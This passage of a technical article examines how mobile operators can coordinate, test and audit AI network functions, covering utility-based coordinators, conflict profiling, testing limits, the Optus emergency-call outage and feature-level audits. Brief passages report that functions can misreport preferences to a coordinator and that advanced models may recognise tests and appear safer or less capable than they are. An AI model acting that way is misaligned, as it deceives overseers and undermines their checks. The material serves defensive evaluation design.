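- **An acceptable range:** the values that keep the function's KPI within a certain percentage of its best level
- **A utility curve:** a score for each possible value on a common scale, such as 0 to 10, which makes goals like low load and successful handovers comparable
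- **A weight:** how strongly this setting affects the function's KPI compared with the other settings the function uses

The function doesn't reveal how it arrived at its scores. Still, if the load balancer scores 5 dB almost as highly as 6 dB, the operator knows that the lower value would work almost as well for load balancing, which the records don't show. But none of the 3GPP report fields described earlier contains a utility curve, so the operator would have to get every vendor to supply one.

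Banerjee uses the prisoner's dilemma from game theory to explain why a coordinator is needed. Each function does better by imposing its preferred value for the shared setting, whatever the other function does, but both do worse if both impose their values than if neither does. This ranking of outcomes is an assumption, though it fits the emulator test in which neither app achieved its goal.

The functions could instead negotiate in pairs, but this takes more messages. With *n* functions, negotiation needs at least *n*(*n* − 1) messages, while the coordinator needs 2*n* − 1. For four functions, that is at least 12 messages, compared with 7.

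Frequent requests could make the settings unstable, so Banerjee suggests recalculating only when a minimum share of the functions request it, such as two out of four. However, the load balancer may at first be the only function that reacts to a match crowd, and its request would then have to wait.

### Two rules for choosing a value

The first rule, which the preview in Banerjee's intent interface also uses, picks the value with the highest product of scores.

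Adding the scores would favour a lopsided pair of 100 and 1 over 50 and 50. Comparing only the lowest scores would favour 25 and 25 over 24 and 76. Multiplying the scores avoids both results, since 50 × 50 is more than 100 × 1, and 24 × 76 is more than 25 × 25. It also works when one function uses larger numbers than another, because doubling all of a function's scores doubles every product and leaves the same winner.

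However, the first rule treats all functions as equally affected by the setting. A change in the CIO might greatly reduce the load in A but barely alter the share of failed handovers. The second rule therefore raises each score *u* to the power of the function's weight *w*. The coordinator first scales the weights to add up to 1.

First rule: choose the value *x* with the largest u₁(x) · u₂(x) · …

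Second rule: choose the value *x* with the largest u₁(x)^w₁ · u₂(x)^w₂ · …

The second rule comes from the Fisher market, an economic model in which buyers with different budgets compete for goods. Here the weights act as the budgets. The table applies both rules to the scores from the earlier preview example, with invented weights of 0.8 for the load balancer and 0.2 for the handover function.

| CIO for cell B | Load balancer's score | Handover function's score | First rule | Second rule |
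|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 dB | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| 3 dB | 0.6 | 0.7 | **0.42** | 0.62 |
| 6 dB | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 | **0.67** |

Changing the weights moves the result from 3 dB to 6 dB, so whoever sets them has great influence over the network. In the thesis, the functions set their own weights using Shapley values, the method behind SHAP. Each function calculates how far its KPI could fall if one setting changed while the others stayed at their best values.

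### The thesis example, recalculated

Banerjee compares the two rules using two artificial functions that share a setting *p*, which ranges from 0 to 100. With the functions' other settings held constant, their utilities on a scale from 0 to 1 are:

u₁(p) = 0.5 · exp(−(p + 50)² / 7200)

u₂(p) = exp(−(p − 50)² / 800)

Within this range, the first function does best at 0 and the second at 50. The calculated weights are 0.339 and 1, or about 0.25 and 0.75 after scaling.

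The best value of *p* under each rule is where the logarithm of the product stops rising. For the first rule, (p + 50) + 9(p − 50) = 0, so *p* is 40. For the second, 0.25(p + 50) + 6.75(p − 50) = 0, so *p* is 46.4. The coordinator tries only whole numbers, so it picks 46.

| | First function's utility | Second function's utility |
|---|---|---|
| At 40 (first rule) | 0.162 | 0.882 |
| At 46 (second rule) | 0.139 | 0.980 |
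| Change in points on a 0-to-100 scale | −2.3 | +9.8 |
| Change relative to its own utility at 40 | −14% | +11% |

The thesis reports that under the second rule, the first function's utility falls by 2.4%, the second's rises by 10.1% and the whole system's rises by 7.7%. These percentages are points on the utility scale, and the 7.7% is the sum of the two changes. The small differences from the table may arise because the functions learn approximate curves. The first function loses about 14% of its earlier utility, a larger proportion than the second gains. Whether 46 is better than 40 depends on whether the operator agrees with the weights.

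The second function's weight is also less reliable than it looks. It is 1 because the function's other setting has no effect at *p* = 50. At *p* = 40, raising that setting from 20 to 60 would increase the function's utility from 0.88 to 0.99. A weight that a function calculates at its ideal value may therefore be wrong for the compromise.

The coordinator can choose a value outside a function's acceptable range. In this example, the acceptable range contains the values that keep a function at half its best utility or more, which are 0 to 36 for the first function and 27 to 73 for the second. The two rules choose 40 and 46, both outside the first function's range, because the coordinator searches from the lowest limit of any function to the highest, here from 0 to 73. If it searched only the overlap, from 27 to 36, both rules would choose 36, with utilities of 0.18 and 0.78. An operator that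 regards the ranges as limits should ask for a coordinator that searches only the overlap.

### Four functions and one transmission power

Banerjee also tested the rules in Nokia's simulator with four functions that share a cell's transmission power. The first rule gave 64 dBm and the second 70 dBm. The table shows how the functions' utilities changed under the second rule.

| Function | Reported change |
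|---|---|
| Coverage and capacity | +12.99% |
| Load balancing | +6.35% |
| Handover robustness | −1.4% |
| Energy saving | −8.76% |

The thesis describes the result as an overall improvement of 9.18%, but this is the sum of the four changes. Their average is 2.3%.

The power levels are also unrealistic. A power of 70 dBm is 10 kilowatts, far more than a normal cell transmits. The largest base station in Adamczyk and Kliks' simulation radiates 42 dBm, or about 16 watts. The test shows that the method can find a compromise between four learning functions, but not that it would produce a gain in a real network.

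The energy-saving function's result depends heavily on how power is scored. Going from 64 to 70 dBm quadruples the transmitted power, from 2.5 to 10 kilowatts, yet the function's utility falls by only 8.76 points. Its score runs from 1 at 20 dBm to 0 at 80 dBm, a range in which 6 dB is a small step. If the function scored watts instead, the same change would look far more serious. Operators should therefore decide how KPIs translate into scores rather than leave this to each vendor.

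The calculation is fast enough with either rule, taking 0.21 milliseconds with the first and 0.35 with the second. Banerjee, Mwanje and Carle also compared the two coordinators in *Towards Control and Coordination in Cognitive Autonomous Networks* (2022).

### Measuring conflicts in a sandbox

An operator can also estimate conflicts from what the functions do, without asking for their preferences. PACIFISTA, which the operator Deutsche Telekom partly funded, does this before the apps go live:

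1. Each app runs alone in a sandbox, such as an emulator, under set conditions. Software logs the settings it chooses and the KPIs that follow.
2. For each setting and KPI, the software draws a cumulative curve, which shows the share of samples at or below each value. The researchers collected at least 3,000 samples per app for each group of users.
3. The software compares the curves of every pair of apps. One measure is the largest vertical gap between two curves, and another is based on the area between them.
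4. It combines the distances for the operator's chosen KPIs into a severity score from 0 to 1.
5. The operator sets the highest severity it will tolerate, and the software admits apps in order of priority as long as no pair exceeds it.

The largest gap detects conflicts well but ranks their severity poorly. If one app almost always chooses lower values than another, the gap is close to 1 whether the values differ by a little or a lot. In two of the tests, the largest gap between the apps' capacity allocations was nearly the same, at 0.98 and 1.00, while the area measure was 0.49 and 0.81 respectively.

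Conflicts with higher severity scores did more harm. For users of high-speed data, a pair of apps with a severity of 0.21 reduced speeds by 16.4%, and a pair with 0.59 reduced them by 31.8%. An operator with a tolerance of 0.25 would have accepted the first pair, so operators should check how much KPI loss a threshold allows before relying on it. Each service also needs its own score, because the same conflicts hardly affected users who needed fast responses, for whom severity never exceeded 0.02.

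Profiling also needs fewer tests than trying every combination. Four functions require four profiles and six comparisons instead of 16 test runs. But separate profiles can't show effects that appear only when functions run together, such as the fall from 20.0 to 17.0 megabits per second in the earlier load-balancing and energy-saving example.

The results also depend on the accuracy of the sandbox and on the conditions tested. Profiles from quiet evenings may show no conflict between a load balancer and an energy-saving function, because neither has to move many phones. PACIFISTA doesn't need the apps' preferences, but it relies on the developer for the list of parameters that each app controls. The operator can check that list against its configuration log.

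### Predicting the combined effect

The severity score doesn't tell an operator how the network will perform when two functions run together. Brach del Prever, Mohamadi and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Conflict Impact on Performance in O-RAN*, estimate this from the same separate profiles. In a direct conflict, the most recent command determines the setting, so a function that acts more often controls it for more of the time:

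Weight of a function = (1 / its interval) ÷ (the sum of 1 / interval for all the functions)

If the load balancer acts every 15 minutes and the handover function every 5, their weights are 1/4 and 3/4. If the load balancer always chose 6 dB and the handover function always chose 1 dB, the CIO would be 6 dB for a quarter of the time. The predicted curve for each setting or KPI is the weighted average of the separate curves.

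The timing of commands can make this calculation inaccurate. If both functions act every 15 minutes, they have equal weights, but if the handover function always acts one minute after the load balancer, the load balancer's value lasts only one minute out of every 15. The researchers suggest correcting the weights for how long each command stays in force.

They tested the method on an emulator with one base station and three phones, using an energy-saving app and an app that maximised speed. The largest gap between the predicted and measured curves was 0.08 to 0.17 for speed, but 0.21 to 0.45 for allocated capacity. The worst result came when the energy-saving app acted five times as often as the other. The energy-saving app always left enough capacity to serve requests and changed it in small steps, so the allocation seldom fell as low as predicted.

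The results for speed are good partly because the test was easy. The two apps' speed curves were only 0.34 apart to begin with, so an error of 0.17 is half the difference between them. The researchers also warn that accuracy may fall when functions react strongly to each other. Load balancing and handover robustness probably do, because each CIO change alters the load and handovers that both functions measure next. The method is therefore most useful for choosing which combinations and intervals to test together in an emulator.

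### Checking what the functions report

In simulation, Banerjee found that a vendor's function could benefit by misreporting its preferences to the coordinator, while making the network as a whole perform worse. Reports can also be unintentionally wrong. A load balancer that learned its utility curve before the new car park opened beside cell B may still give 6 dB a high score, although cell B now fills up on match evenings.

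A coordinator that relies on reports therefore needs independent measurements. The operator can apply 3 dB and 6 dB on randomly chosen match evenings, measure the load and download speeds in both cells, and calculate the scores itself. Suppose that the load balancer reports 0.6 for 3 dB and 0.9 for 6 dB, but the operator's measurements give 0.65 and 0.7. With the same weights as before, and the handover function's scores unchanged, the second rule gives:

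| CIO for cell B | Result with reported scores | Result with measured scores |
|---|---|---|
| 3 dB | 0.62 | **0.66** |
| 6 dB | **0.67** | 0.54 |

The coordinator would choose 6 dB based on the reports but 3 dB based on the measurements. The operator can't measure every value under all conditions, so it might start with the settings where a small change in the scores would alter the choice. The operator can also set the weights itself, since they reflect how much it cares about crowding relative to dropped calls.

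## What observation from outside cannot establish

An operator can check a vendor's utility curve against its own measurements, but those measurements have limits too. They cover a finite number of decisions, made under whatever conditions arose, and engineers usually read them as averages. Longer records reduce some of these limits but not others.

### Failures too rare to appear in a trial

Suppose a load balancer makes 10,000 decisions in a trial and none of them causes a failure, such as a burst of dropped calls. The true failure rate could still be above zero, because a function that seldom fails will often get through a trial without failing. If the rate is p and the n decisions are independent, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance only 5%:

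(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For 10,000 clean decisions, the bound is 0.03%.

A network with 10,000 cells and one decision per cell every 15 minutes makes 960,000 decisions a day. At a rate of 0.03%, 288 of them would fail. The trial's result is consistent with anything from no failures to about 288 a day. To lower that upper limit to one failure a day, the operator would need 2.88 million decisions without a failure. A trial in 40 cells makes 3,840 decisions a day, so this would take 750 days. The vendor would probably have updated the model several times by then, and each new version restarts the count.

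Real decisions also depend on each other, which weakens the evidence. Conditions in cell A at 18:15 are much like those at 18:00, so a function that handles one will usually handle the other. If the four decisions in each hour always succeed or fail together, 10,000 decisions provide only as much evidence as 2,500 independent ones. The bound on the failure rate then rises to 0.12%, or 1,152 failures a day.

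A record without failures is even weaker evidence if failures depend on something that seldom happens. Five cells need about three weeks to make 10,000 decisions. If the load balancer fails only on match evenings and those weeks contain three matches, the sample size is 3. The approximation 3/n is too rough for such a small sample, but the exact formula gives a 95% upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/3), so after 10,000 decisions without a failure, the load balancer could still fail on up to 63% of match evenings.

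Dependence between failures also makes them occur together. An average of 288 failures a day could mean 288 every day, or none for 29 days and 8,640 on the thirtieth. A short trial is more likely to miss the second pattern, which could overwhelm the control room.

The operator can tighten the bound by choosing its test cases. Suppose engineers believe that nearly all failures occur in the 1% of decisions made when cell A is very crowded. If they run 10,000 such cases in an emulator and see no failure, the 0.03% bound applies to only 9,600 decisions a day. That leaves about three possible failures a day, a bound about 100 times tighter from the same number of tests. This works only if the engineers are right about where failures occur and the emulator is realistic enough. The measured errors of digital twins give reason to doubt the emulator's realism.

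Full deployment also supplies evidence quickly. If the decisions were independent, one day without failures across the whole network would reduce the bound to about three failures a day. But full deployment also exposes every customer to the test. That may be acceptable when a failure means a slow download that the next round corrects, but not when it means a lost emergency call.

### Functions that agree on every recorded input

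A clean record also doesn't show what a function will do in conditions outside the record. Suppose two load balancers both set cell B's cell individual offset (CIO) to 6 dB when cell A is more than 85% full and B has room. The first treats B as having room if its load is below 60%, and the second if it has fewer than 200 phones.

| Situation (invented numbers) | A's load | B's load | Phones in B | First function | Second function |
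|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet afternoon | 50% | 30% | 90 | 0 dB | 0 dB |
| Ordinary evening | 88% | 45% | 140 | 6 dB | 6 dB |
| Match, with B's car park full | 95% | 85% | 310 | 0 dB | 0 dB |
| Television crew streaming beside B | 88% | 95% | 120 | 0 dB | 6 dB |

If the log contains only situations like the first three, the two functions have identical records, and a surrogate tree could imitate both perfectly. But when a television crew arrives and a few phones fill cell B with live video, the second function sends more phones there even though the cell has no spare capacity.

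Two AI functions can make the same decisions for different reasons, even when the training software has no fault. *Can We Trust AI in 6G?* (Jiang, Huang and Wang, 2026) points out that one function may follow the conditions in the 3GPP specification while another relies on a pattern that happened to hold in its training data. Comparing every decision with the specification can't distinguish them, because the check covers only the decisions. The paper concludes that someone has to look inside the function.

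That conclusion is too strong for differences an engineer has thought of, since a single emulated case with high load and few phones would distinguish the two load balancers above. But for any finite set of tests, another function passes them all and differs elsewhere, and testing everything soon becomes impractical. A function with ten inputs, each at one of ten levels, has 10 billion combinations. At 1,000 tests a second, running them all takes about 116 days. With two more inputs it takes nearly 32 years, and a function that remembers earlier inputs would need tests of whole sequences.

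Most of those untested functions are contrived, and training is unlikely to produce them. A load balancer that has behaved sensibly in many varied situations will probably behave sensibly in similar ones, but it is unclear which situations count as similar. An engineer would compare the evening with the television crew to a match, because B is full in both, whereas the second function would handle it like an ordinary evening.

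The function's own confidence score may not give a warning. Neural networks that classify images often give high-confidence answers on data unlike their training data, according to *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (Houben, Abrecht and colleagues, 2021), a survey of AI safety methods with many examples from automated driving. The survey recommends separate detectors for unfamiliar inputs, since no training set can realistically cover every situation. An operator could use such a detector to switch to the fallback, but in this example it would have to check combinations of inputs, because a load of 95% and a count of 120 phones are each ordinary on their own.

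### Bounding harm without predicting behaviour

An operator doesn't need to predict a function's output if every output that can take effect is tolerable. This is the strongest practical argument for using hidden functions, and it is sound for some kinds of harm. With the hysteresis and margin from the first example, keeping the sum of the two CIOs at or below 6 dB prevents ping-pong between A and B, whichever model sets the values. A guard that requires B to be less than 60% full would also have stopped the second function's mistake, even though nobody foresaw the television crew.

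Both protections work because the harm depends only on the applied settings and on quantities that the guard measures. The argument weakens when the harm also depends on something else. For example, if a certain phone model drops calls whenever it changes cells under heavy load, a guard that measures only cell loads will allow every move that causes the problem.

Limits on actions also don't prevent harm from inaction. A load balancer that leaves every CIO at 0 dB during a match stays within all its limits while cell A becomes unusable. The operator can set the fallback to take over under certain conditions, such as when cell A stays above 90% full for half an hour, but the protection then depends on how well the fallback works.

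Decisions that are acceptable one at a time can also be harmful together, as Belter and Głąbowski warn. Suppose cells A, D and E all border B, which is 45% full. At 18:00, a function proposes a CIO of 6 dB for B in each of the three cells. The guard checks each proposal separately and accepts all three because B's current load is below 60%. If each change adds 18 percentage points, as the change in A did earlier, B ends up 99% full. The guard could avoid this by adding the expected effects of the changes it has already accepted to B's current load, but it would need good estimates of those effects.

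The operator has to ask whether it can list the harms it wants to prevent and measure what leads to them. It usually can for ping-pong handovers and overloaded cells, but it may not know that there is anything to measure when the harm falls on a small group of customers.

### Averages that hide failures

A network-wide KPI can improve while service for some people becomes much worse. If a group accounts for a share s of all calls and its failure rate rises by d, the overall rate rises by only s × d. In the invented example below, a load balancer relieves crowded cells by moving phones at the border to a weaker signal.

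| Group | Calls | Dropped before | Dropped after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phones at the border | 10,000 | 100 (1%) | 600 (6%) |
| All other phones | 990,000 | 4,950 (0.5%) | 3,960 (0.4%) |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 5,050 (0.51%) | 4,560 (0.46%) |

The operator's dashboard would report almost 10% fewer dropped calls, while phones at the border drop six times as many.

On 18 September 2025, many customers of the Australian operator Optus could not reach Triple Zero, the national emergency number, for about 14 hours. Information Age's *Optus staff may face termination over fatal Triple Zero outage* links the outage to multiple deaths. Davis (2025), in *Optus update*, reports that the chief executive, Stephen Rue, told a Senate inquiry that human error in a routine firewall upgrade caused the outage, so this was not an AI failure.

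Optus later published an independent review by Kerry Schott, which TelSoc's *News and Events* describes. Shortly after midnight, engineers locked a gateway in South Australia without first diverting its traffic. Ordinary calls failed briefly, then were routed through other gateways. Each emergency call needed a new registration attempt, and most of these attempts failed. Of 605 emergency calls, 150 connected, 84 through other parts of the Optus network and 66 through competitors' networks.

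Optus monitored emergency calls with nationwide totals, which hid the failures in individual states. Rue told the inquiry that the outage was also harder to detect because other calls kept working.

Telstra, the operator that answers emergency calls for the whole country, didn't notice the problem either. It receives an average of 32,000 emergency calls a day, according to iTnews' *Telstra emergency call ops did not spot Optus triple zero outage*. If calls arrived evenly, the 455 that failed would be about 2.4% of those Telstra would expect in 14 hours. Telstra told the inquiry that the change was within normal daily variation, and that its systems contained no evidence of missed or failed calls. The records showed no failures because the failed calls had never reached Telstra's systems. When a KPI looks reassuring, an operator should therefore check whether the failures it worries about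 would be counted.

Finer data alone might not have been enough. The review found at least ten mistakes, of which the monitoring was only one. Two alerts appeared early in the work, and Nokia's engineers, who ran Optus's network operations under contract, attributed the first to the planned change. Checks afterwards showed call failures rising, but nobody noticed. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025) objects that the review judges these engineers with hindsight, since such signals are often ambiguous at the time. The objection also applies to hidden functions, because rolling out a new one will produce alarms that engineers half expect.

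Five customers identified the problem when they contacted Optus that day, but the call centre's script focused on immediate danger and no one passed their reports on. An ambulance service alerted Optus at 13:31, and Optus declared a major incident 20 minutes later. Complaints are a useful check on averages because each one comes from a specific person and place.

Responsibility stayed with the operator even though a contractor did much of the work. In July 2026, Australia's communications regulator took Optus Mobile to court over 1,005 alleged breaches of its emergency-call obligations, each with a maximum penalty of A$250,000 (ACMA, 2026).

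One remedy is to divide each KPI into smaller groups, but the number of groups grows quickly. Dividing by 100 areas, four types of call and 25 phone models makes 10,000 groups, so a million calls would give each group 100 on average. Even if none of a group's 100 calls failed, its true failure rate could be as high as 3%. More groups would also produce more false alarms, as happens in drift tests. The operator has to decide which groups matter most, and emergency calls are clearly among them.

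Where real calls are scarce, the operator can make test calls. By February 2026, Optus was making about 2,000 emergency test calls a day across small regions, according to TelSoc's *CommsDay Story of the Week* (2026). Test calls are good for finding severe failures, but not those that affect only a small share of calls. If 75% of calls in a region were failing, as in the outage, the chance that five test calls there would all succeed is about one in 1,000. But five successful calls show only that the region's failure rate is probably below 45%.

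Test calls also have to resemble the calls that might fail. In laboratory tests for the review, Apple and Samsung phones responded differently when the gateway was unavailable. A successful test call from one phone model would therefore be weak evidence about another.

### Optimising the measure

A KPI can also mislead because the function is optimized to improve it. Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. In an earlier example, ping-pong handovers lowered the failure rate by adding easy successes. A function can also improve a KPI by removing difficult cases from it.

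Suppose the operator judges a load balancer by one KPI, the average download speed of 5G phones in cell A. Of 100 phones there, 90 receive 20 megabits per second and ten at the edge receive 2, so the average is 18.2. The load balancer moves those ten to a 4G cell, where they receive 1 megabit per second. Even if the other 90 phones gain nothing, the KPI rises by about 10%, to 20, although ten phones are now slower.

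An operator might have found from past data that A's average speed was a good guide to customer satisfaction. That could have been correct as long as nothing moved slow phones out of the count. Once training rewards a higher average, it may lead the function to settings that make the average a poor guide.

Chance can also make a plan look better than it is. Suppose 100 plans for the CIOs would all give customers the same speed, but each short test of a plan has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5 megabits per second. On average, the plan that tests best will appear 1.25 megabits per second faster than it is, because it was the luckiest of 100. A second test of that plan would expose this error but not the 4G problem, because the average speed in cell A would rise every time.

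The operator can protect itself by judging the function on measures it was not trained on. The operator could track each phone's speed even after the phone moves to another cell, or count complaints from the area. In the example, the average over all 100 phones falls slightly, from 18.2 to 18.1, and the ten slow phones would stand out in any list of individual speeds.

These separate measures lose their value if the vendor keeps adjusting the model until it does well on them. If each of 20 unimproved versions has an independent 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The operator can reduce this problem by changing some of the measures between versions and telling the vendor only whether each version passed.

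A test of a language-model agent that drafts network changes may also be unreliable because the agent recognises it. O'Brien warns in *Evaluation Awareness* that the most advanced models increasingly detect when someone is testing them, and in some cases can use this awareness to appear safer or less capable than they are. A clean record in an emulator is therefore weaker evidence for such an agent than for a load balancer, since there is no reason to expect a simple function that turns traffic counts into CIO values to recognise a test. Watching the agent in live use may not fully make up for this weakness, because tests by the UK's AI Security Institute indicate that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). The operator should therefore apply the same independent checks to every live proposal.

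### Which limits more data would ease

More data helps most with failures that are rare but occur in familiar conditions. Each additional decision without a failure lowers the upper bound on the failure rate, provided the model stays the same and the decisions are reasonably independent. More calls also make small groups easier to examine, and repeated tests reduce random error.

An operator can learn about local events faster by gathering data from many places. Fifty stadiums provide as many match evenings in one season as one stadium does in 50, though cells near different stadiums may not behave alike. This does not work for events that affect the whole network at once. If a load balancer misreads the time on days when the clocks change, data from 10,000 cells still covers only two such days a year. If a storm has a 10% chance of occurring each year, there is a 59% chance that five years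 of records contain none.

Before the outage, Optus cut the time a phone keeps trying an emergency call from 600 seconds to 10, because some phones of one model couldn't reconnect after a failed call. According to TelSoc, the shorter time appears to have made phones less likely to switch to another network during the outage. Records from days when every gateway worked, however many, could not have revealed this effect, but a test that deliberately disabled a gateway might have.

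If a KPI leaves out the people a function harms, collecting more of the same data can't correct it. Nor can more of the same data show whether a load balancer responds to a cell's load or to its number of phones when the two always rise together. To solve either problem, the operator needs a new test or measure, or information about how the vendor built the function. For example, a list of the model's inputs would show whether it receives the cell's load at all.

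## What vendors could disclose without revealing the whole model

With a list of a model's inputs, operators can answer questions that years of logs leave unresolved, and the list gives competitors little help in copying the model. Vendors could disclose several other details with similar benefits and little risk, but the standards don't require them to reveal how the model works. ETSI notes that 3GPP does not standardise ML models or their algorithms.

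In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued that an auditor who can only query a system misses problems that two other kinds of access would help to find. White-box access covers the system's internal workings, while "outside-the-box" access covers information about how developers built and tested it. The paper concerns AI in general, but its distinctions also fit network functions.

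| What the vendor discloses | Question it answers about the load balancer | Likely cost to the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation and training conditions | Did the training data include crowded match evenings? | Staff time and some hints about its data |
| Confidence scores | Which CIO values need a second look? | Work to make the scores reliable |
| Explanations of single outputs | Why did the CIO go to 6 dB last night? | Extra computing, and clues about which inputs matter |
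| Inspection by an independent auditor | Does the function respond to load, or to something that usually rises with it? | Fees, staff time and the risk of a leak |
| The model itself | What would the function do in any situation the operator can describe? | Most of the trade secret |

### Documentation and training conditions

An engineer with a list of the load balancer's inputs could have predicted, without running a test, that it would send phones to the cell full of live video traffic.

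The range of the training data is also useful, but ranges for single inputs can mislead. Suppose the vendor states that the data covered loads from 0 to 100% and from 10 to 350 phones per cell. The evening with the television crew, at 95% load and 120 phones, is within both ranges. A table counting the training examples for each combination of load and number of phones would be more informative. If it showed no examples with a load above 90% and fewer than 150 phones, the operator could switch to the fallback whenever that combination occurred. The vendor would disclose only the counts and could keep the data itself private.

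3GPP's record for a model has fields for its training context, its intended context and the context in which it is running. An operator could compare these to detect when a model is working outside its training conditions. However, the contexts have no field for traffic levels, so a model trained on data from quiet villages and one trained on data from city centres could have similar entries.

Vendors write the documentation themselves, and operators can check only parts of it. For example, if the documentation lists every input that affects the cell individual offset (CIO), an operator can change an unlisted input in an emulator and check that the CIO stays the same.

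### Confidence scores

A confidence score is useful if it matches how often the function is right. A CIO value can't be right or wrong in the way a forecast can, so the vendor and operator first have to agree on what the score predicts, such as the chance that B stays below 80% full for the next hour.

The operator can then check the score against its own counters. Suppose the load balancer gives 200 decisions a confidence of 90%, but B stays below 80% after only 150 of them (75%). If the decisions were independent and the score accurate, that share would rarely fall below about 86%. The load balancer is therefore overconfident, and the operator can treat its "90%" as 75% in a guard's rules without waiting for a new model. The operator should repeat the check for busy hours, because a score can be accurate on average but far too high during matches.

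Detailed scores also help a competitor imitate the model, since each score reveals more than the CIO value alone. A vendor worried about this could round the scores to the nearest 10%, which would still be precise enough for a guard.

### Explanations of single outputs in Release 19

Clause 6.5.7 of 3GPP's Release 19 specification briefly covers how to explain individual model outputs, meaning why a model produced a certain result from certain input data. According to ETSI, an explanation might identify the critical features in the training or inference data. For example, the explanation could be that the load balancer set the CIO to 6 dB because cell A was 88% full and cell B only 45%.

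The clause's only requirement is that the management system "should" be able to report explanations to an authorised consumer, so a vendor can conform to the specification without offering any. The producer generates the explanations, so for a purchased function, the vendor's software would explain the vendor's model.

Much of the published clause's wording resembles *Add solution and evaluation for ML explainability in inference* (2024), a 3GPP proposal from the vendors Nokia and Huawei and the operators NTT DOCOMO and Verizon. The proposal distinguishes local explanations, which concern one output, from global explanations, which describe how a model works across many or all inputs. The proposal's requirements all concern local explanations, and the published clause doesn't mention global ones.

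The proposal contained two new fields. The first was a yes-or-no flag that an operator could use to request an explainable model, because the producer may have to prepare the training data or choose a technique with explanation in mind. The published list of fields in a training request has no such flag, so the operator would have to make the request in the purchase contract. The second was a text string in the inference report. Free text is easy to add to a standard, but two vendors could fill it in so differently that software could not compare their explanations. The proposal left the choice of a suitable explanation for each model to later work, and the published clause specifies neither a method nor a measure of accuracy.

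### How an operator could check an explanation

An explanation can be wrong even if it sounds plausible. "Cell A was crowded" would convince most engineers, including on an evening when the function was in fact responding to the clock. With an emulator or a test copy of the function, the operator can find out whether the named inputs mattered:

1. It collects 100 decisions and their explanations.
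2. For each decision, it sets the input named as most important to its value in an ordinary hour and records whether the CIO changes.
3. It restores that input and does the same with one that the explanation doesn't name.
4. It compares the two counts.

The explanations are informative if the CIO changes in 80 cases when the operator alters the input they name, but in only 10 when the operator alters a different one. If the counts are 30 and 28, naming an input at random would have worked almost as well.

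One failed case doesn't prove that an explanation is false. Suppose the function sets 6 dB if A is more than 85% full or if the fixture list shows a match. On a crowded match evening both conditions hold, so removing one changes nothing, even though both are true reasons. The operator would have to remove both to change the setting.

The operator can also test the explanations against a known cause, such as the failed counter described earlier. It can set the reading from B's load counter to zero in the emulator, which makes B look empty, and check whether the explanation for the resulting CIO includes B's load as a cause.

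Even an accurate explanation may be of little use. If the explanation is "A's load was high" both when the CIO is set to 3 dB and when it is set to 6 dB, an engineer can't tell what would have led to the other value. The operator could test this by showing engineers a set of explanations and asking them to predict the CIO in slightly different conditions. All these checks apply to explanations supplied by the vendor. An operator can also make its own explanations by querying a function, without relying on the vendor's account.

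### Inspection by an independent auditor

An auditor could examine the model for the operator and report the findings without sharing the model itself. Casper and colleagues discuss technical, physical and legal safeguards for such audits. For instance, the auditor might work on the vendor's premises, or use software that analyzes the model without releasing its parameters.

Internal access makes the search for failures more efficient. Without it, an operator testing a function with ten inputs has to choose which of billions of combinations to try. If the function is a neural network, an auditor with access to the model can calculate which small change in the inputs would change the output most, make that change, and repeat until the search reaches a harmful setting.

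Casper and colleagues also concluded that audit results are hard to interpret unless the auditors disclose what access and methods they had. "Passed an independent audit" could mean that someone examined the model's internals, or only that someone reran the vendor's usual tests. The result also applies only to the version of the model that was audited.

In July 2026, Jiang and colleagues proposed a way to audit network functions from their internal computation. It applies to functions built on language models. While such a model processes an input, its layers produce large sets of numbers called activations. A sparse autoencoder, which is a second trained network, converts these into many separate features, only a few of which are active at once. The audit looks for features that correspond to conditions in 3GPP specifications, and it has three steps:

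1. **Find the features.** Engineers turn a condition, such as the A3 handover condition from the first example, into a short program that returns true or false. They give the model many scenarios and look for features that are strongly active when the condition is true and weak when it is false.
2. **Test whether decisions depend on them.** The auditor removes these features from the computation. It also removes the same number of randomly chosen features for comparison, since any model gets worse if it loses enough of them.
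3. **Check each live decision.** If the A3 condition is true, the matching features should be active and the function should decide on a handover. If the features are inactive, the audit flags a shortcut, even if the decision is correct. If they are active but the decision contradicts them, it flags a "routing failure".

The researchers applied the first two steps to a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, which they had adapted to answer questions about fourth-generation network signalling. They built 5,000 tasks from logs recorded in field tests and set aside 1,000 for evaluation. The adapted model answered 59.2% of those correctly, compared with 10.0% before adaptation. Its features matched 12 of the 15 concepts the researchers looked for.

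| Features removed | Effect on correct answers |
|---|---|
| 58 features linked to handovers | From 96% to 0% on handover tasks; 8.5 points lower on other tasks |
| 58 random features | Less than 2 points lower on either group |
| All features linked to any concept, in the last layer | From 59.2% to 4.2% on all tasks |
| The same number of random features, in the last layer | From 59.2% to 46.8% on all tasks |

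The handover result is strong evidence that this model's answers about handovers depend on those features. A similar test on another model, Gemma-2-2B, also affected handover tasks about ten times as much as other tasks. But finding features that match concepts does not show that a model is competent. In each of the eight models the researchers compared, between 45% and 52% of the features matched a concept, including two models that answered fewer than one task in ten correctly.

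The evidence for the third step is weaker. The model answered questions about recorded signalling and did not control a network, and the researchers have not measured how often flagged decisions are wrong. Suppose the audit flags 1% of 9,600 daily decisions and one in 48 of those is harmful. Engineers would receive 96 alerts a day, two of them for harmful decisions. Jiang and colleagues suggest building some functions that deliberately use a shortcut and others that follow the rule, then counting how often the audit tells them apart. This would be a good test to run before any operator lets the audit block live decisions.

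The method also doesn't work for most of the functions in this field. According to the paper, the regression, tree-based and reinforcement-learning functions common in radio networks can't be decomposed into features as the method requires. A decision tree clearly can't be, because it has no activations, though engineers can read a small tree directly. The reason is less obvious for reinforcement learning, since many of those functions are neural networks, which do have activations. The paper doesn't explain the exclusion further.

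Load balancing is also difficult to audit because the audit needs a written condition to compare the features with. 3GPP defines when a phone should report a stronger neighbour, but not when a function should raise the CIO, so an operator would have to write its own condition, such as "A above 85% full and B below 60%". The audit would then test whether the function uses the operator's rule, and a function with a better rule would fail.

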